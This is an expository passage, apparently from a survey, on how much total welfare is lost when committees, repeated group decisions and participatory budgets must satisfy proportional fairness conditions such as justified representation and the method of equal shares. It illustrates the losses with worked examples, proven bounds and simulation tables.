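Many group decisions have several parts, each of which must be chosen whole or not at all. A council has a fixed number of seats, a city funds a list of whole projects, and friends on a trip pick one restaurant for each meal. A minority can get some of the seats, projects or meals it wants, so these decisions can be made fairer without lotteries or divisible budgets.

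### Justified representation

Suppose a committee has $k$ seats and each agent approves any number of candidates. Her utility is the number of candidates she approves who win a seat, and utilitarian welfare is the total number of approvals the elected candidates received. The utilitarian rule therefore elects the $k$ most approved candidates. With ten seats, if 51 agents approve one list of ten candidates and 49 approve another list, the first list wins every seat.

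*Justified representation* protects groups large enough to deserve a seat. With $n$ agents and $k$ seats, if at least $n/k$ agents (the number per seat) all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must have an approved candidate on the committee. In the example, giving the 49 one seat satisfies this condition, and welfare falls only from 510 to 508.

Satisfying the condition does not ensure high welfare. If no $n/k$ agents approve the same candidate, even a committee whose members nobody approves satisfies it. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, therefore measure the loss using the committee with the highest welfare among those that satisfy the condition.

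Their worst profile comes from earlier work by Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron. Take nine agents and nine seats. Three agents approve the same nine candidates, and each of the other six approves one candidate whom nobody else likes. Since $n/k = 1$, every agent counts as a group and must have a representative. Six seats go to the private candidates and three are left for the shared ones. Welfare is 3 × 3 + 6 = 15, compared with 27 if the shared candidates take every seat, so the ratio is 0.56. With $k$ agents and $\sqrt{k}$ of them in the large group, the ratio is

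$$\frac{2k - \sqrt{k}}{k\sqrt{k}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}} - \frac{1}{k},$$

which is 0.19 for 100 seats.

Elkind and colleagues prove that the loss cannot be much worse than this. They fill the committee in two stages. In the first, they repeatedly add the candidate approved by the most unrepresented agents, as long as at least $n/k$ of those agents approve her. This guarantees justified representation, because the first stage would have continued if $n/k$ unrepresented agents still approved a common candidate. In the second, they fill the $r$ empty seats with the most approved remaining candidates.

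If $r$ is large, welfare is high because the committee includes the $r$ most popular candidates, who provide at least $r/k$ of the best possible total. If $r$ is small, the first stage has found almost $k$ separate groups of $n/k$ agents. This leaves few other agents to support the most popular candidate, who therefore has at most $(r+1)n/k$ supporters, so the best possible total is low. With 100 seats, the two effects are about equally strong at $r = 10$, and together they guarantee about 0.17 of the best possible total.

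A computer can run this procedure quickly, but finding the best committee with justified representation is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing an approximation substantially better than order $1/\sqrt{k}$.

Requiring justified representation does not lower the maximum *coverage*, the number of agents with at least one representative, because some committee with the highest possible coverage always satisfies it. A stronger condition, *extended justified representation*, can reduce coverage by up to a quarter. It says that if $\ell n/k$ agents approve $\ell$ candidates in common, at least one of those agents must approve $\ell$ committee members. Suppose there are 20 agents and ten seats. Ten agents approve the same five candidates, and the other ten each approve one candidate whom nobody else approves. The first group is entitled to all five of its candidates, which leaves five seats for the others,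 so 15 agents have a representative. Giving the first group one seat and the others nine would raise this to 19.

### Losses in simulated committee elections

Elkind and colleagues also estimated the typical loss. They generated 100 elections from each of three random models, with 100 agents, 100 candidates and ten seats. Under impartial culture, each agent approved each candidate with probability 0.1. In the other two models, agents and candidates had random positions on a line or in a square, and agents approved candidates within a fixed distance. They had agents approve ten candidates on average in each model, because earlier work had found justified representation especially demanding at that level. They then used an optimisation program to find the best committee with and without the condition.

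| Model | Welfare lost to justified representation | Welfare lost if coverage must also be the highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 0% | 12% |
| Line | 4% | 21.5% |
| Square | 1.5% | 25% |

The theoretical worst case for ten seats is a loss of about 47%. The condition has no effect under impartial culture because the agents the utilitarian committee leaves out almost never agree enough for it to apply. The ten most popular candidates have about 15 approvals each, so about 20 agents approve none of them. The committee violates the condition only if ten of those 20 approve the same losing candidate, but a losing candidate has on average at most two supporters among them. On the line, agents who are close together approve the same candidates, so ten neighbouring agents who approve no one on the committee can easily agree on a losing candidate.

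### Equal shares and its empty seats

The *method of equal shares* gives each agent a budget of $k/n$ and sets the price of a seat at 1. A candidate's supporters split her price as evenly as their remaining budgets allow. At each step, the method elects the candidate for whom the highest individual payment is lowest, and it stops when no candidate's supporters can afford her. It often stops before filling all $k$ seats, and someone must then decide how to fill the rest.

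*Completing Priceable Committees* (Brill and Peters, 2023) illustrates this with 24 agents, 12 seats and 22 candidates. Each agent has a budget of 1/2, and a seat costs 1. Eight agents approve the same 12 candidates, so the utilitarian committee is those 12, with a welfare of 96. Under equal shares, the eight pay 1/8 each for a candidate and run out of money after four. Smaller groups buy five more. Four agents each have a favourite nobody else likes, and they can buy nothing because each can pay for only half a seat.

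The nine members have 65 approvals in total. Filling the last three seats with the most approved candidates adds 3 × 8 = 24, for a ratio of 89/96, or 0.93. (The printed figure is 86/96, which does not fit the other numbers.) Giving those seats to the favourites of three of the four unrepresented agents adds only 3, for a ratio of 0.71. In this example, the way the last seats are filled therefore affects welfare more than the proportional part of the method does.

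Brill and Peters prove that equal shares, with any remaining seats given to the most approved candidates, has a worst-case welfare ratio of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. The proof relies on a condition called EJR+, which requires that if $\ell n/k$ agents all approve a candidate who did not get a seat, at least one of them must approve $\ell$ committee members. A popular candidate can then lose only if her supporters already have, on average, at least roughly half their proportional share, as in the proof for core mixtures.

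Extended justified representation does not guarantee this, because it protects a group only if its members have $\ell$ candidates in common. A large group that agrees on one candidate but otherwise has varied tastes may get much less. Brill and Peters show that one rule satisfying extended justified representation has a worst-case ratio that shrinks almost as fast as $1/k$.

They also show that the *greedy justified candidate rule* reaches the best possible guarantee, $2/\sqrt{k} - 1/k$. The rule looks for a candidate with at least $\ell n/k$ supporters who each approve fewer than $\ell$ of the members elected so far. It elects the one with the largest such group, repeats this until no such candidate is left, and fills the other seats by approval count.

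Proportional approval voting picks the committee with the highest score, where each agent contributes 1 for her first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. These sums grow like a logarithm, so the rule is a committee version of the Nash rule. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, proves that the rule guarantees a ratio of $2/\sqrt{k} - 2/k$, and gives the same figure for equal shares after a correction to the original result.

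The next table compares these guarantees with those for other rules in Lackner and Skowron's *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (2018). Sequential proportional approval voting adds members one at a time by score. Phragmén's sequential rule divides the burden of each member among her supporters and keeps the largest burden as small as possible. The Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises coverage.

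| Rule | Proven welfare ratio | With 100 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy justified candidate | $2/\sqrt{k} - 1/k$ | 0.19 |
| Equal shares, filled by approvals | $2/\sqrt{k} - 2/k$ | 0.18 |
| Proportional approval voting | $2/\sqrt{k} - 2/k$ | 0.18 |
| Sequential proportional approval voting | $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ | 0.05 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | $1/(5\sqrt{k}+1)$ | 0.02 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | $1/k$ | 0.01 |

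The figures for the two sequential rules may be far too low, since nobody has shown that the rules can lose this much. In Lackner and Skowron's experiments, proportional approval voting gave the best compromise between total approvals and coverage, and both sequential rules did almost as well.

The Chamberlin–Courant figure is exact. Suppose there are $k$ seats to fill, a large crowd approves the same $k$ candidates, and $k-1 $ other agents each approve a different candidate whom no one else approves. The rule elects one of the crowd's candidates and all $k-1$ of the others, which represents everyone but achieves little more than $1/k$ of the maximum welfare. Like the egalitarian rule for mixtures, it gives a crowd no more than it gives a single agent.

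### Why square roots recur

The worst-case ratio for committees, $2/\sqrt{k} - 1/k$, has the same form as the Nash rule's bound for mixtures, with seats in place of agents. In both worst cases, one crowd agrees, everyone else is isolated, and a proportional rule gives each agent an equal share of the decision. A larger crowd gets more of the decision, but each share given to an isolated agent then loses more welfare, because it could have pleased the whole crowd. The two effects balance when the crowd's size is the square root of the number of shares.

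For mixtures with a fixed number of alternatives, several agents can support each minor alternative, which changes the worst-case ratio only slightly, to $2/(1+\sqrt{m})$.

### When candidates differ in quality

So far, agents have valued every approved member equally. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (Boehmer, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate a quality score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a funded project will be completed. An agent's utility is the total quality of the members she approves.

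There are two natural ways to adapt justified representation. Suppose $n/k$ agents all approve a candidate of quality 0.9. The *threshold* version entitles the group to a member of quality at least 0.9. The *value* version is satisfied if one agent in the group has approved members whose qualities add up to at least 0.9, so two such members of quality 0.5 are enough.

The threshold version can greatly reduce welfare even when all candidates are almost equally good. In a September 2026 example by Boehmer and colleagues, there are as many agents as seats. Everyone approves the same $k$ candidates of quality just below 1, and each agent also approves a private candidate of quality 1. The threshold version entitles every agent to a member of quality 1, so the private candidates take all the seats.

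With ten seats and a quality of 0.99 for the shared candidates, each agent then has a utility of 1, compared with 9.9 if the shared candidates had won. The ratio is 0.10, and it stays close to $1/k$ for any number of seats $k$. All ten agents would be better off without the guarantee, so this loss, unlike the earlier ones, does not come from protecting a minority at a majority's expense. The value version avoids the loss because a utility of 9.9 more than satisfies every agent's claim.

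Ordinary justified representation can also lose nearly all of the total quality, but only if some candidates are nearly worthless. Suppose one agent approves $k$ candidates of quality 1, and each of the other $k-1$ agents approves a private candidate of low quality. The private candidates must take all but one seat. With ten seats, the ratio is 0.55 if their quality is 0.5, and it approaches 0.10 as their quality approaches 0. The value version allows the same loss.

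For the value version, Boehmer and colleagues prove a welfare ratio of at least $h/(8\sqrt{k})$, where $h$ is the lowest quality of any candidate and $k$, the number of seats, is at least four. The factor of 8 makes this a weak guarantee for small committees. Even with $h$ close to 1, it exceeds $1/k$ only for committees of more than about 64 seats.

They also consider making it harder to claim a seat for a weak candidate, so that one of quality 0.5 needs twice as many supporters as one of quality 1. There is always a committee that honours these reduced claims and keeps at least three quarters of the highest possible total quality, whereas the ordinary condition can reduce that total to nearly $1/k$ of its maximum. Total quality counts each member once, however many agents approve her. If we measure agents' total utility instead, even the reduced claims can lower it to about $2/\sqrt{k}$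 of its maximum, or less.

### Decisions taken round after round

*Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) studies groups that choose one alternative in each of several rounds. An agent's utility is the number of rounds in which she approves the choice, and her preferences may change from round to round. In the introductory example, a group of friends must plan 40 meals. Asian food is the choice of 55% of them, European of 25%, Oceanic of 10% and South American of 10%. Voting on each meal separately produces 40 Asian meals. A proportional plan has 22 Asian meals, 10 European, 4 Oceanic and 4 South American. The average friend then gets the food she wants at 38.5% of the meals instead of 55%, a welfare ratio of 0.70.

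Their definition of proportionality entitles each agent to an outcome she approves in at least $1/n$ of the rounds in which she approves something, with that number rounded down. Without rounding, this guarantee may be impossible to meet, because two agents who always disagree cannot each get their way in half of three rounds.

If every agent approves something in every round, some proportional outcome always has a welfare ratio of at least

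$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{1}{n},$$

and the bound is exact when $n$ is a perfect square. The worst profile has the familiar form. With 25 agents and 25 rounds, five agents always want the same alternative and the other 20 each want a private one. The best total is 125. Each of the 20 is entitled to one round, so the highest proportional total is 5 × 5 + 20 = 45, and the ratio is 0.36.

The proof for $n$ rounds constructs a fair outcome. Let $s$ be the largest number of agents who approve the same alternative in any round. The group picks the most popular alternative in the $s$ rounds with the strongest support. This satisfies at least $s$ agents, and the remaining $n - s$ rounds are enough to give each of the others a round of her own. For longer periods, the group can repeat this every $n$ rounds.

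Elkind and colleagues also show that requiring proportionality never lowers the highest utility that can be guaranteed to the worst-off agent. The same is true of individual fair share for mixtures.

Whether the loss fades over time depends on the guarantee. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, studies a version of justified representation in which a group earns a claim by agreeing often. If a fraction $q$ of the agents have a common choice in $t$ rounds and $qt$ is at least 1, at least one of them must approve the outcome of some round. However long the process runs, one satisfied round per agent is enough to meet every claim. With $\ell$ rounds, at least as many as there are agents, the welfare ratio is therefore at least

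$$\frac{\ell - n + 2\sqrt{n} - 1}{\ell},$$

which approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. The table gives the lowest ratios for 25 agents.

| Rounds | Justified representation over time | Proportionality for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 250 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

The loss in the middle column shrinks because the guarantee becomes weaker. After 250 rounds, an isolated agent may have liked the outcome of only one round, although her proportional share is ten. In the last column, her entitlement and the group's welfare loss both grow with the number of rounds.

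Teh proves that stronger conditions can also cause a large welfare loss, even when there are many times more rounds than agents. Suppose a group that makes up a fraction $q$ of the agents agrees in $t$ rounds. *Proportional justified representation* requires that at least $qt$ rounds, rounded down, have an outcome that someone in the group approves. Under this condition and two stricter ones, the ratio can be as low as order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

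### City budgets and real votes

In participatory budgeting, the outcome is a set of projects with different costs, and the size of the welfare loss depends on how we measure satisfaction. We can count the funded projects a voter approves, or add up the money spent on them.

Suppose a city has 100 residents in ten neighbourhoods of ten people, and a budget of 100. One neighbourhood wants 100 flower beds, which cost 1 each. Each of the others wants its own playground, which costs 10. An equal division pays for ten flower beds and nine playgrounds. If we measure each resident's satisfaction by the number of funded projects they want, the total is 190, compared with 1,000 if the city funds only flower beds, a ratio of 0.19. If we measure it by the money spent on those projects, the total is 1,000 in both cases, so the equal division loses no welfare.

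Unequal costs also undermine the general guarantees. With more and cheaper flower beds, the first ratio would approach 0.10, even though the neighbourhoods are all the same size. Brill and Peters note that Fairstein and colleagues, in an earlier study of welfare guarantees in participatory budgeting, proved mostly impossibility results.

The usual method of funding projects in order of votes does not always maximise welfare either. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want only a concert hall that costs the whole budget of 100, and the other 40 want ten small projects that cost 10 each. Funding by votes builds the hall. Under equal shares, the 60 have a combined budget of only 60 and cannot pay for it, while the 40 buy four small projects. The hall no longer fits into what is left, so filling up by votes adds the other six small projects, and the majority gets nothing. If welfare is measured by the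 money spent on projects each resident approves, the equal-shares outcome has 0.67 times the total welfare of the hall. If it is measured by the number of funded projects each resident approves, the equal-shares outcome has a total of 400 and the hall has 60.

The Polish town of Wieliczka used equal shares in a participatory budgeting vote. It handled unspent money by varying the budget, which means raising each voter's notional budget until the selected projects would cost more than the actual budget.

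Researchers can also run different rules on past ballots from Pabulib, an online library of participatory budgeting votes. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024) used this data in *Harm Ratio* to compare how fairly prominent rules treat voters. They measured how much better off one voter could be if the city could disregard one other voter's interests. They found that this measure distinguishes between the rules and agrees well with existing fairness measures for participatory budgeting. Core outcomes often also maximised welfare in the budgeting data of Fain, Goel and Munagala, but neither finding gives the percentage of welfare that a city gives up.
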